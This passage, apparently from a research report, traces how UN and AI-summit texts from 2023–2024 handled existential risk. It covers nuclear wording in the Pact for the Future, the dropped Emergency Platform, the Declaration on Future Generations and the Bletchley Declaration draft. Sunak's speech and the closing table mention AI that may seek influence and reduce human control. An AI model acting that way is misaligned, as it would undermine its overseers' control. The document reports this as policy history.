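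The important change came in Rev.2, which attributed the existential threat to nuclear war rather than to the weapons themselves. The earlier wording is very hard to reconcile with nuclear deterrence, because if the weapons threaten humanity, every country that keeps them contributes to the threat and the obvious remedy is to get rid of them. The new wording is compatible with deterrence, since a nuclear-armed government can reply that its arsenal exists to prevent a nuclear war.

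Rev.2 also introduced "could", which was convenient for the nuclear powers but also made the claim more accurate. A large nuclear war might kill billions of people through famine, but researchers disagree about whether it could cause extinction or an irreversible collapse. The evidence supports about as much as "could pose an existential threat" on the academic definition.

The adopted text moves even this weaker claim out of the nuclear action (Action 25 of 56) and into the introduction to the peace chapter, 14 paragraphs earlier. There, governments say they are concerned about the growing risks of a nuclear war that could pose such a threat. Like the chapeau, the introduction does not commit anyone to action.

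What replaced it in Action 25 was mostly agreed language:

- The statement that a nuclear war would bring devastation on all humankind, and that governments must make every effort to avert it, comes from the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.
- The formula that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought" goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and the five nuclear powers in the treaty repeated it in January 2022. Earlier drafts had "can never be won". The adopted text restores the exact wording and puts it in quotation marks.
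- The sentence that makes the elimination of the danger of nuclear war the "immediate goal" comes from the General Assembly's special session on disarmament in 1978.

In that 1978 document, governments warned of "self-extinction". The 2024 negotiators could have reused this warning, which already had consensus behind it and was stronger than anything in their own drafts. They instead borrowed from a different paragraph and softened it, changing the aim from "halt and reverse the arms race" to "avoid an arms race".

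The demands on nuclear-armed states weakened in the same way. The zero draft and Rev.1 called on these states to discuss further cuts in their arsenals. Rev.2 asked them not to threaten countries without nuclear weapons and to refrain from inflammatory rhetoric. The adopted action does not address them as a group. In it, governments recommit to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, but the text omits the earlier statement that elimination is the only absolute guarantee against their use. It also replaces "deep concern over the slow pace" of disarmament with deep concern over its "state", and it doesn't mention the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

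Russia is the best-documented objector. Dialogue Initiatives' *An Uncertain Summit, Amidst an Uncertain Future for the UN* reports that Russia objected to nuclear language throughout the talks. At the adoption, Russia's representative singled out the provisions on disarmament. But not every change should be attributed to Russia, because the United States, Britain, France and China also rely on deterrence, and any of them might have resisted a sentence that treated the weapons themselves as the threat.

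### The disappearance of the Emergency Platform

In his policy brief of March 2023, Guterres had asked the General Assembly to give him and future secretaries-general standing authority to convene the Emergency Platform. The secretary-general would decide when a shock was severe enough, after consulting governments and the heads of the main UN bodies. His examples included a pandemic, an accident or attack with a biological agent, a major disruption of the internet, and an unforeseen "black swan" event.

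The zero draft gave the Secretary-General much of what he had asked for. Governments would encourage him to write protocols and to convene an emergency platform if a shock affected several regions of the world. To reassure sceptics, the co-facilitators also stated that the platform would not be a permanent body, would respect states' sovereignty, and would not affect the mandate of any existing UN organ.

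Rev.1 was more favourable to the plan. It changed "encourage" to "request", which gave the Secretary-General a clearer mandate because a "request" to him in a UN resolution is an instruction. He would consult governments about the protocols, and each platform would last for a limited time.

By July governments were requesting only the protocols, including criteria for starting and ending a platform. A new clause protected the Security Council's role in maintaining peace. These safeguards suggest that the plan's opponents feared a secretary-general could declare a crisis and then start coordinating matters that governments or the Council wanted to control.

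The platform was dropped from the draft late. Häring (2024), in *Emergency powers for the UN Secretary-General are quietly dropped from the Pact*, wrote on 21 September that it had been there until a few days before. His blog post is hostile to the plan and useful mainly for the date. Under the drafts, Guterres could have called a meeting and asked people to make commitments, but none would have let him give orders to a government, although Häring describes the platform as a power to declare a global state of emergency.

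Action 54 of the adopted Pact asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. In Rev.2, governments would uphold his role to "coordinate the whole multilateral system" in a crisis, but the final version weakens this to "promote the coordination" of it.

Negotiators also added an exception to the definition of a complex global shock. The adopted text states that an armed conflict "does not by itself constitute" one, though its effects might. Negotiators had kept war out of the Sendai Framework nine years earlier, and here they partly excluded it again. As a result, the action on responding to global disasters only indirectly covers nuclear war, which governments describe in the peace chapter as a possible existential threat.

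Just before the Pact was adopted, a UN official listed the paragraphs that would or might need extra money. The list did not include the paragraph on complex global shocks in Action 54, which gives some idea of how much governments expected from that action.

No Emergency Platform appears to have been set up by December 2026, and the action has no deadline. Guterres could already bring agencies together informally without permission, as he did in March 2022 when he formed a group to deal with the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on food, energy and finance. He wanted the Pact to secure agreement in advance on how a platform would work, but it didn't. His term ends on 31 December.

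### Where governments and campaigners fought

The language linking climate change to war is the clearest comparison for judging how contentious existential risk was. The zero draft urged the Security Council to consider climate change when it set the tasks of peacekeeping missions. Rev.1 and Rev.2 each had a separate action on the subject, but the adopted Pact has none. Devex's *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future* reports that negotiators removed the language after staunch objections from Russia and other large emerging economies.

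That passage would have given the Security Council a new subject to consider, and possibly a reason to involve itself in countries' environmental policies. The sentence on existential risk assigned no work to any UN body. This contrast supports the view that the phrase stayed in the text because it was harmless, although it doesn't prove that nobody objected to it.

The zero draft called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. Rev.1 left this out, climate campaigners protested publicly, and the phrase was back by the time governments adopted the Pact. Governments had already accepted it at the Dubai climate conference in December 2023, so its defenders could present it as agreed language, but the campaign plausibly mattered too, since the phrase returned after the protests. Nothing comparable happened to the sentence on existential risk.

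The text on biological risks, which many existential risk researchers consider among the most serious, became stronger. In the zero draft, governments only recognised the need to anticipate and prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate releases of biological agents. Rev.2 added prevention and a promise to develop "possible legally binding measures" against biological weapons, and both stayed in the final text. The promise closely follows the mandate that members of the Biological Weapons Convention gave a working group in December 2022. Governments probably accepted it because they had already agreed to do this work.

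The best-known appeal about existential threats in these months was an open letter from The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, and the Future of Life Institute. They published it on 15 February 2024 and called for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. The signatories included Ban Ki-moon, the businessman Richard Branson, and Charles Oppenheimer, a grandson of the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs. They asked for money for the move away from fossil fuels, a fair pandemic treaty, new talks on nuclear arms, and global governance of AI.

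The letter cannot be the source of the Pact's phrase, because the co-facilitators had circulated the zero draft three weeks earlier. Its signatories also addressed world leaders in general, who might have responded outside the Pact. The letter could have encouraged delegations to keep the wording, but its effect on nuclear policy is hard to see, because the call for nuclear-armed states to discuss further reductions was already in the zero draft and was gone by September.

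Campaigners also met the co-facilitators. The UN held a civil society conference in Nairobi on 9 and 10 May, and Leendertse and Gertze thanked participants for "invaluable perspectives". Rev.1 is dated 14 May, which left four days to use anything new from it, although the two ambassadors had already consulted some of the same groups. Since Rev.1 had no chapeau, any influence on the sentence about existential risk could only appear in drafts from July or later.

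### The vote before the adoption

The co-facilitators put Rev.3 under a silence procedure until 3 September. In the cover letter, also part of the United Nations' *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* (2024), Gertze reminded delegations that less than a month remained. According to IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024), UN officials announced at a briefing on 5 September that silence had been broken. IISD's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) refers to "a series of broken silence procedures", and delegates arriving that Sunday morning still did not know whether the Pact would pass.

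According to the official record, the United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), Philémon Yang of Cameroon, the Assembly's President, opened the summit and gave the floor to Sergey Vershinin of Russia. Vershinin said governments had promised to agree the text in advance by consensus, but several delegations had not agreed, so "we have nothing to adopt today". He said delegations had never met to negotiate the text together, paragraph by paragraph, and accused the co-facilitators of including provisions dictated mainly by Western countries. He wanted the talks to continue.

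Vershinin introduced an amendment for Belarus, Nicaragua and Russia in case the Assembly went ahead anyway. The United Nations (2024) news service also named Iran, North Korea and Syria among its backers. The amendment invoked Article 2(7) of the Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. It also stressed that governments make the UN's decisions and that the organisation should avoid duplicating work.

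The Republic of the Congo replied on behalf of the African Group and moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico and Cameroon spoke for the motion. Mexico said that nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, said the amendment's substance had come up and the negotiators had ignored it. Both statements could be true if Russia and its allies had pressed the principle of non-intervention but produced this text only at the end. Belarus asked delegations to consider the amendment on its merits.

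The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. The abstainers included China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Venezuela has no recorded vote, probably because it had lost its voting rights over unpaid dues. Yang then asked whether he could assume that the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact. Nobody called for a vote, and the Assembly adopted it.

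Vershinin had predicted that the West would "hide behind the back of the global South", but the African Group itself stopped his amendment, with a motion that most developing countries supported. Within the group, Sudan voted against the motion and Algeria abstained. Even so, the vote is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Pact was essentially a Western text.

None of those who spoke for the amendment mentioned the chapeau's sentence on catastrophic and existential risks. They disputed how the co-facilitators had run the talks and whether the Pact protected states from interference. Vershinin came closest to the subject when he warned that, if the amendment failed, Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus, especially on disarmament, the participation of non-governmental organisations and the UN human rights office. He did not say whether disarmament included the peace chapter's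 statement about nuclear war. Argentina also distanced itself from the Pact during the summit, mainly because it thought the UN was restricting countries' freedom to choose their own policies.

The votes of the nuclear-armed states don't suggest a hidden dispute about existential risk either. The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel supported the motion, Russia and North Korea opposed it, and China and Pakistan abstained. All nine share an interest in weak disarmament language, so they would probably have voted more alike if the dispute had been about that language. The low-lying island states, which had done most to bring the word "existential" into diplomacy, also split. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands voted for the motion, while Kiribati and the Maldives abstained.

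### A grave diagnosis and modest commitments

Vershinin called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that", a complaint that many supporters of a stronger Pact could have shared. He was partly reassuring governments that they had taken on no new obligations, but the description fit much of the text. Mexico's representative, who backed the Pact, said his country would also have liked to propose amendments and called the text "the best result possible".

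The gap between the chapeau and the actions is clearest where earlier drafts made firmer commitments. Rev.1 and Rev.2 recommended that the General Assembly hold a fourth special session on disarmament, but the adopted text recommends only "work that could support preparation" of one. Rev.1 set a 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The adopted text has no deadline and leaves open whether the result should be a treaty. The chapeau does not specify which existential risks are most likely or who is responsible for reducing them, though a government that believed it faced rising existential risks would presumably want to know both.

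The sums were also small. The UN official who spoke before the adoption estimated that one group of requests in the Pact would cost between $1.5 million and $1.8 million in 2025. The total would be higher, since he could not yet estimate the cost of several others. But the Pact mostly asks governments to act at home or through other organisations, and the UN's budget would not show that spending, so the small sums are weaker evidence than they appear.

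Defenders of the Pact can reasonably say that 193 governments would never have accepted the document critics compare it with. The UN presented Action 25 as the first multilateral recommitment to nuclear disarmament in more than a decade, and the last two review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 2015 and 2022, had both ended without agreement. Dialogue Initiatives quotes Guterres telling the Assembly that "we cannot wait for perfect conditions". The Pact's two annexes, on digital technology and future generations, also contain more specific commitments than its chapeau.

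This defence works better for the nuclear action than for existential risk as a whole. Governments disagree so deeply about nuclear weapons that restating an old goal takes effort. There was no comparable obstacle to asking for a definition of existential risks or a regular assessment of them, both of which Guterres had suggested in 2021. Either request could have gone next to the sentence in the chapeau.

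Governments also gave themselves two more years to show results. Under the zero draft, they would have reviewed progress by the end of the Assembly's eightieth session, in September 2026. Under the adopted text, heads of state and government will meet at the start of the eighty-third session, in September 2028.

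## The Declaration on Future Generations, draft by draft

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), the second annex to the Pact, contains neither "existential" nor "catastrophic", although the Pact itself uses both. The Declaration was the natural place for governments to write about existential risk, since human extinction would leave no future generations. None of its published drafts contained either word.

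### What the Oxford brief asked for

Researchers had published a detailed proposal more than a year before the drafting began. Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, wanted governments to define future generations, affirm their value and promise to protect their interests. Ord was one of the four authors, along with Anne-Marie Slaughter, who ran the American think tank New America. They wanted the declaration to concentrate on four subjects:

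- a sustainable planet
- responsible development of new technology
- managing and monitoring existential risks
- long-term development.

Hale and colleagues thought a short list was essential. They took the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their model, which has fewer than 1,800 words in English, and warned that drafters would face pressure to add "parochial interests and pet issues". A sceptical delegate could have seen existential risk as one of those issues.

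Their practical argument was that prevention costs less than recovery. Before COVID-19, the United States spent under $10 billion a year on preventing pandemics, and the world probably spent not much more than twice that. Some projections of the pandemic's lasting economic cost exceed $50 trillion. These totals don't measure how much of the damage extra spending would have prevented, but doubling the world's spending over the previous decade would have paid for itself if it had reduced the cost of the pandemic by about 0.4 per cent.

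They also argued to developing countries that most people born in the rest of this century will live in the global South, so giving future generations a voice at the UN would largely strengthen the South's voice there.

### The dialogues of spring 2023

The ambassadors of the Netherlands and Fiji started work on the declaration in June 2022. Jamaica's ambassador took over from Fiji's in March 2023, and the new pair held three discussions between experts and governments over the next month.

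The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations Summary of dialogues* does not mention extinction or global catastrophe. The closest it comes is a question governments left open, about how to deal with risk and uncertainty over long periods. Cecil Abungu of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was one of the speakers, but according to the summary he described African Indigenous communities that put later generations' interests ahead of their own, and stressed legal commitments and ethical codes. He may have said more, since each speaker gets only a few lines. Other experts explained forecasting tools, Lithuania's parliamentary committee on the future, and the Welsh law that created a commissioner for future generations.

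That June the two ambassadors proposed nine guiding principles in the United Nations' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations*. Three of the four Oxford subjects have a clear counterpart there. The closest match for the fourth is a principle on preparing for "various future global shocks", the same broad category that Guterres was using for the Emergency Platform. The paper says that the "survival and prosperity of generations to come" depend on the sustainability of the planet, but the word "survival" does not appear in the zero draft. Governments then postponed the negotiations to finish preparing for a summit on the Sustainable Development Goals that September.

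### How the drafts changed

Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands and Brian Wallace of Jamaica circulated the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* in March 2024. They followed it with *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* in May, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* in July and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* in August. They made a last set of changes in September, which the analyst Javier Surasky describes on his blog (Surasky (2024), in *Declaration on Future Generations*). The three most revealing passages developed as follows:

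| Version | Future generations' chance to thrive | Special Envoy | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 March | their "rights" to thrive "must be guaranteed" | governments "encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one | no mention |
| Rev.1, 31 May | their "ability" to thrive "must be guaranteed" | "encourage" | no mention |
| Rev.2, 2 July | their "opportunity" to thrive "must be ensured" | "request" | no mention |
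| Rev.3, 13 August | as in Rev.2 | governments "take note of" his proposal | "seeking a safer world without nuclear weapons" |
| Revised text, 9 September | as in Rev.2 | "take note of" | "the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" |
| Adopted text, 22 September | as in Rev.2 | "take note of" | no mention |

The zero draft gave future generations rights in three places. Besides the right to thrive, it mentioned their right to health and, more generally, their "needs, interests and rights". Rev.1 removed "rights" from the general phrase. Rev.3 replaced their right to health with a promise by governments to protect "the right" to health, without saying whose, for the well-being of present and future generations. Brandt and Wallace also changed the preamble's "obligations to future generations" to a "pledge" in Rev.2. The adopted text still says that people alive today should act responsibly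 towards future generations, but no longer says that future generations have a claim on anyone.

Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reported that governments had acknowledged the need to consider future generations' rights. That would have fairly described the zero draft.

The general sentence on risk also became weaker. In the zero draft, governments recognised that today's challenges and risks, "if left unaddressed, will compound harm to future generations", and that these challenges were now easier to foresee. Rev.1 kept the challenges and risks but dropped the harm. Rev.2 added "opportunities" to the list. The original would have given advocates a reasonable basis for asking governments to consider extreme risks, but the final version expresses no particular concern.

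### Why the risk words never appeared

One explanation is a rule the co-facilitators adopted in May. IISD reported that, to avoid duplication, they did not bring forward new proposals on matters governments were already negotiating in detail for the Pact or the Global Digital Compact. The Pact's zero draft had mentioned existential risks since January, so the rule would have given them reason to reject similar wording.

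The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because Brandt and Wallace did not apply it strictly. They added a line on nuclear weapons in August, while governments were still arguing about the same subject in the Pact. The rule also came after the zero draft, which they had based on what governments sent them in February. The simplest explanation is that few governments, if any, asked for existential risk to be included. If a delegation did raise it in a meeting or in written comments, the co-facilitators were evidently not persuaded.

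Unfamiliar vocabulary was a problem even when the ideas were mild. In a letter of 2 July, Brandt and Wallace (2024) wrote that some delegations had asked for an explanation of "future-proofing", "futures literacy" and two similar terms. They had explained the terms at a meeting on 1 July. Rev.2 still includes "futures literacy" but no longer refers to future-proof decisions. These delegations would probably have had more questions about existential risk.

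The declaration also became the kind of list that Hale and colleagues had warned against. It isn't much longer than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but it covers migration, physical education, the return of museum pieces and alternatives to gross domestic product. It does clearly define future generations as those that "do not yet exist", as the Oxford brief had recommended. Ban and Guterres had made the same distinction before the brief, so the wording is weak evidence of the brief's influence.

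### The broken silence of August 2024

On 13 August, Brandt and Wallace (2024) put Rev.3 under a silence procedure until 4 p.m. on Friday 16 August. Several delegations objected before the deadline. *The UN Silence Has Been Broken!* (Roguski, 2024) reproduces the co-facilitators' message of 21 August, which lists the disputed paragraphs. Roguski is a campaigner hostile to the process, but his copy lists 20 numbered paragraphs, the same total that IISD reported. It also lists the opening of the section on guiding principles.

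The objections covered almost half of the 43 paragraphs, including those on human rights, families, climate change, technology, nuclear weapons, women's equality, the legacy of past injustices, Indigenous peoples, migration and health. The paragraph on preparing for future global shocks also drew objections, but its wording did not change afterwards.

No delegation broke silence over the definition of future generations, their "opportunity" to thrive, or the paragraph on the Envoy and the review. Surasky's *Broken Silence* concludes that the main obstacles were old divisions that had little to do with future generations. The list supports this conclusion, although by August the co-facilitators had already weakened the passages that gave future generations rights or representation.

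Surasky also says that the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several members of the G-77 broke silence. The co-facilitators named no country in their message of 21 August. Surasky may have had other information, but in the same post he mistakenly calls the United Kingdom a co-facilitator, when it was the Netherlands, and includes a paragraph on education that is not on the official list. His account of who objected is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

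The United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024) gives this some support. It records a debate on 7 October in which governments explained their positions. Pakistan, speaking for a "like-minded group" of 16 countries that included Russia, China, Egypt and Iran, said the group had formally objected to some provisions by breaking silence. Pakistan was discussing the Pact and its annexes together, so its statement does not establish that the group objected to the declaration. But in their letter of 9 September, which Surasky quotes, the co-facilitators attributed the objections to "some delegations and one group", and they may have meant this group.

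By then only two delegations were still objecting, according to the same letter. One disputed the paragraphs on families and on peace, which included the nuclear line, and the other disputed those on historical inequalities and migration. The co-facilitators also warned that the unfinished talks on the Pact might affect three paragraphs, including the one on peace.

The co-facilitators had just strengthened the nuclear line, but the final texts that Assembly President Yang sent governments on 20 September omitted it (United Nations, 2024). The paragraph on families had also gained praise for "family-friendly and family-oriented policies". Both changes would have suited Russia, which resisted nuclear language throughout the summit talks and generally favours traditional language on the family. On 7 October its representative endorsed the declaration "in its entirety", while distancing Russia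 from parts of the Pact and the digital compact. This is circumstantial evidence that Russia objected, and another government could have done so.

At least one nuclear power must have accepted the goal itself, because governments recommitted in the Pact to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Negotiators may have removed the line from the declaration to satisfy the last objector, or to avoid repeating the same argument. Egypt expressed "immense regret" over the deletion. Without the line, the declaration named no weapon or technology that could threaten humanity's survival.

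### Governments' reasons and the advocates' replies

Ban's 2013 report had already raised the argument that people who do not exist cannot hold rights. The published drafts do not show whether a delegation used this argument to get the word "rights" removed. In October, British and American diplomats made a narrower legal point. The United Kingdom said that the declaration was not a legal document and could not impose obligations or liability on anyone. It added that the text could not make states responsible under rules that did not exist when they acted, which looks like a response to the paragraph on remedying "past tragedies". The United States said that the Pact and its annexes did not create or change any rights or obligations under international law.

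Basson, Liebenberg and Wewerinke-Singh (2025) argue that the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which legal experts adopted in 2023, affirm obligations that already bind states. The principles rest partly on the observation that human rights treaties do not limit their protection to people alive today. That is a fair reading of the wording, but it does not show that the governments that signed the treaties meant to protect people born centuries later. Basson and colleagues also call the principles a "progressive interpretation" of the law, which suggests that they go somewhat beyond what most governments currently accept.

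Losing the word "rights" mattered less to researchers worried about extinction. Hale and colleagues had asked governments to protect future people's interests, and the International Court of Justice later referred to those interests without having to decide whether the unborn hold rights. Rights are also an awkward basis for preventing extinction. People born after a government pollutes a river can complain that it violated their right to health, but if humanity dies out, there will be no later people whose rights were violated. The case for preventing extinction has to rest on something else, such as the interests of people alive at the time or the value of humanity's continued existence.

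In the 2023 dialogues, some participants worried that attention to future generations would take resources from people alive now. Governments stressed poverty and reform of the international financial system. After the declaration was adopted, Egypt said that ending poverty and hunger must be an essential goal in carrying it out.

The answer in the dialogues was that protecting future generations mostly means developing today without harming people who come later. Chelceé Brathwaite, a youth speaker, added that vulnerable countries would probably have the largest share of future people and gain most from achieving the Sustainable Development Goals. These are good replies to the charge that the declaration was a distraction for rich countries. But the summary also suggests that present and future needs "can be viewed as one and the same". That argument made the declaration easier to accept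 but gave up much of the reason for having one. If the needs were the same, a government could fulfil the declaration by carrying out its existing development plan, and would have no extra reason to prepare for a rare disaster that could end human history.

**Reproductive rights.** Canada regretted that the declaration did not include sexual and reproductive health and rights, and the European Union said that universal access to reproductive health must extend to future generations. Iran, however, recorded reservations about reproductive rights in the Pact and its annexes, and insisted on "the family" instead of "families". None of the published drafts mentions reproductive health, so opponents did not have to remove it. Canada treated the Pact and its annexes as a single text, so that the Pact's references to reproductive rights would also apply to future generations.

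This dispute was connected to the one about rights, because opponents of abortion could try to apply the rights of people not yet born to a fetus. The Maastricht Principles address this possibility by stating that they recognise no right of an embryo or fetus to be born. There is no public evidence that this concern led the co-facilitators to replace "rights" with "ability", but it would have given governments that support abortion rights a reason to accept the change.

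In the dialogues, governments asked whether an envoy and a new forum would duplicate existing UN work. Nudhara Yusuf, another youth speaker, replied that duplication was more likely when nobody was responsible for coordination and sharing knowledge. She may have been right, but an envoy would need enough authority to coordinate agencies that have their own budgets and governing bodies, and governments were not offering that. In October Venezuela was still warning against duplication and against new processes that not every member state had agreed to in advance.

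Supporters also disagreed about how much they had gained. Peace Child International's *Commentary on the Zero Draft* called the March text a missed opportunity to apologise to future generations for today's excessive consumption. In CIVICUS Lens' *Civil society will help bring the UN Declaration on Future Generations*, a representative of the Bahá'í International Community called the adopted text "a tremendous victory" and compared it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which also began as words on paper. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. In 1948 the UN already had a Commission on Human Rights, which went on to draft binding treaties, whereas the 2024 declaration created no permanent body to continue the work.

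### What happened to the institutions

The zero draft had given governments four options, which they could combine, for continuing work on the subject at the UN: an envoy, an annual forum or high-level meeting, an item on the General Assembly's agenda, and an annual report. In June, Lena Winzer of the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations asked for all four in *Feedback on the Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (Winzer, 2024).

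This looked possible for a few weeks. Rev.2 provided for a meeting only every five years, but it strengthened the wording on the envoy from "encourage" to "request". The co-facilitators then settled on a much weaker version in Rev.3, which governments adopted unchanged. It provides for one meeting and one report but no agenda item, and in it governments neither request nor oppose an envoy.

Governments only took note of Guterres's proposal for a Special Envoy, so he could still appoint one, but without a mandate from them or a promise of money. The job had also become narrower. In 2021 he had wanted the envoy to represent everyone born over the coming century, whereas the declaration describes one who would "support the implementation" of its text.

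Guterres does not appear to have appointed anyone by December 2026. From 2025 he cut posts across the UN because governments, especially the United States, were not paying their dues in full and on time. A new senior post would have been hard to defend, although he has not publicly given this as the reason. The choice now passes to his successor, who takes office in January 2027.

Guterres could set up the Futures Lab without a resolution, and it began work in 2023. It mainly trains UN staff in foresight and connects specialists in different agencies. The laboratory he proposed in 2021 was more ambitious, and its remit included catastrophic risks. The declaration does not name the lab, but it encourages "anticipatory planning, foresight and futures literacy" throughout the UN, which the staff can cite when they ask for funds. The lab has lasted longer than the other proposals partly because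 it required so little of governments.

Before the drafting began, Guterres had dropped the idea of giving the Trusteeship Council a new role. When the senior UN official Guy Ryder presented the plans for future generations in spring 2023, he listed a declaration, an envoy and a new forum under the General Assembly, but not the council. Changing the council's role would probably have required an amendment to the UN Charter, which needs ratification by two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments agreed in 2005 that they should delete the council from the Charter, but they have not done so. None of the drafts of the declaration mentions the council. The forum, which was meant to replace the idea of a new role for the council, later shrank to a single meeting.

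Governments will meet to review the declaration during the General Assembly's eighty-third session, which runs from September 2028 to September 2029. The next Secretary-General has to report beforehand on what governments and the UN have done to carry it out. The report will be difficult to write, because the declaration contains no numerical targets and its only deadline is the review itself. A government could cite almost any policy on schools, clean energy or public health as evidence that it had kept its promises, and the declaration doesn't require it to say what it has done about the risk of extinction.

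## AI catastrophe in the declarations of the AI summits, from 2023

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 governments and the European Union agreed in a written declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. The British government chose the guests and led the drafting, so it did not need the consent of all 193 UN member states. Ten months later, the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations that named no technology capable of threatening humanity.

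### The open letters and the decision to host

The summit followed two public appeals. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk was among the first thousand or so signatories, but no laboratory stopped.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that asked for much less than a halt to AI development. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) quotes the statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were unlikely to sign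 a call to halt their own work.

British policy that March was to regulate AI lightly and encourage innovation. But on 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the same three companies, and the official account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The New Statesman (2026) reports that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed such a threat. The 24 May meeting shows that Sunak had encountered the idea at least six days before the extinction statement came out, and some of the statement's signatories may have introduced him to it.

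Sunak announced the summit in early June on a visit to Washington, where, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023), he sought President Biden's backing. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) gives several explanations for his interest. Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, thought Sunak had begun sounding the alarm in earnest only after FLI's March letter. Tudorache was criticising Sunak, so he had no obvious reason to overstate FLI's influence. Other observers pointed to Britain's search for influence after leaving the EU, its wish to attract AI companies, and Sunak's unpopularity before an election.

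Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies. These explanations fit together reasonably well, since the letters and the company heads had made the subject respectable and no other intergovernmental forum had made it its focus.

In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak warned that humanity might lose control of AI completely, though he called this an extreme and unlikely case. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for him. Sunak also quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, which is much firmer evidence of influence than anything available for Guterres's report or the Pact. But he was speaking for his own government, and the sentence did not appear in the text his guests approved.

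### The advisers and their funders

Sunak appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as his representatives to prepare the summit. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology firms, and Black had been a deputy national security adviser (Ditchley Foundation, *Jonathan Black*). Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in April against a race to "God-like AI", chaired the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. Hogarth's taskforce worked with outside groups including the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested models for dangerous abilities.

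Some journalists and campaigners objected to the links between these people. Byline Times (2023) focused on Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and an adviser to the taskforce. In 2017 he worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, and lived with its director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million that year, and Karnofsky later advised ARC. The British technology department did not respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, adds that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, from which Clifford had taken a sabbatical to do the government job.

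Open Philanthropy had disclosed its connections with Christiano when it announced the OpenAI grant. Because of these connections, a minister who heard the same warning from several of these groups should not have counted each one as fully independent. The connections don't show that the funding produced the summit. The taskforce's advisory board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who did not depend on philanthropists.

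Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, raised a different objection, telling ITPro Today that talk of superintelligence distracted governments from harms AI was already causing. Hassabis answered that "you don't want to wait till the eve of AGI" (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) before discussing its dangers. That is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't settle how much of a summit's limited attention the subject should get.

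In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and realise the benefits. The poll is weak support for Sacks's claim, because an Ipsos survey had already found a similar gap, 78 to 35 per cent, in 2022, before either open letter appeared.

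### The Bletchley Declaration and its draft

Bloomberg obtained a draft of the declaration dated 16 October. Comparing the passages that Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives an idea of what changed in the last two weeks:

| Subject | Draft, 16 October 2023 | Adopted text, 1 November 2023 |
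|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| What developers must take care with | "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems |

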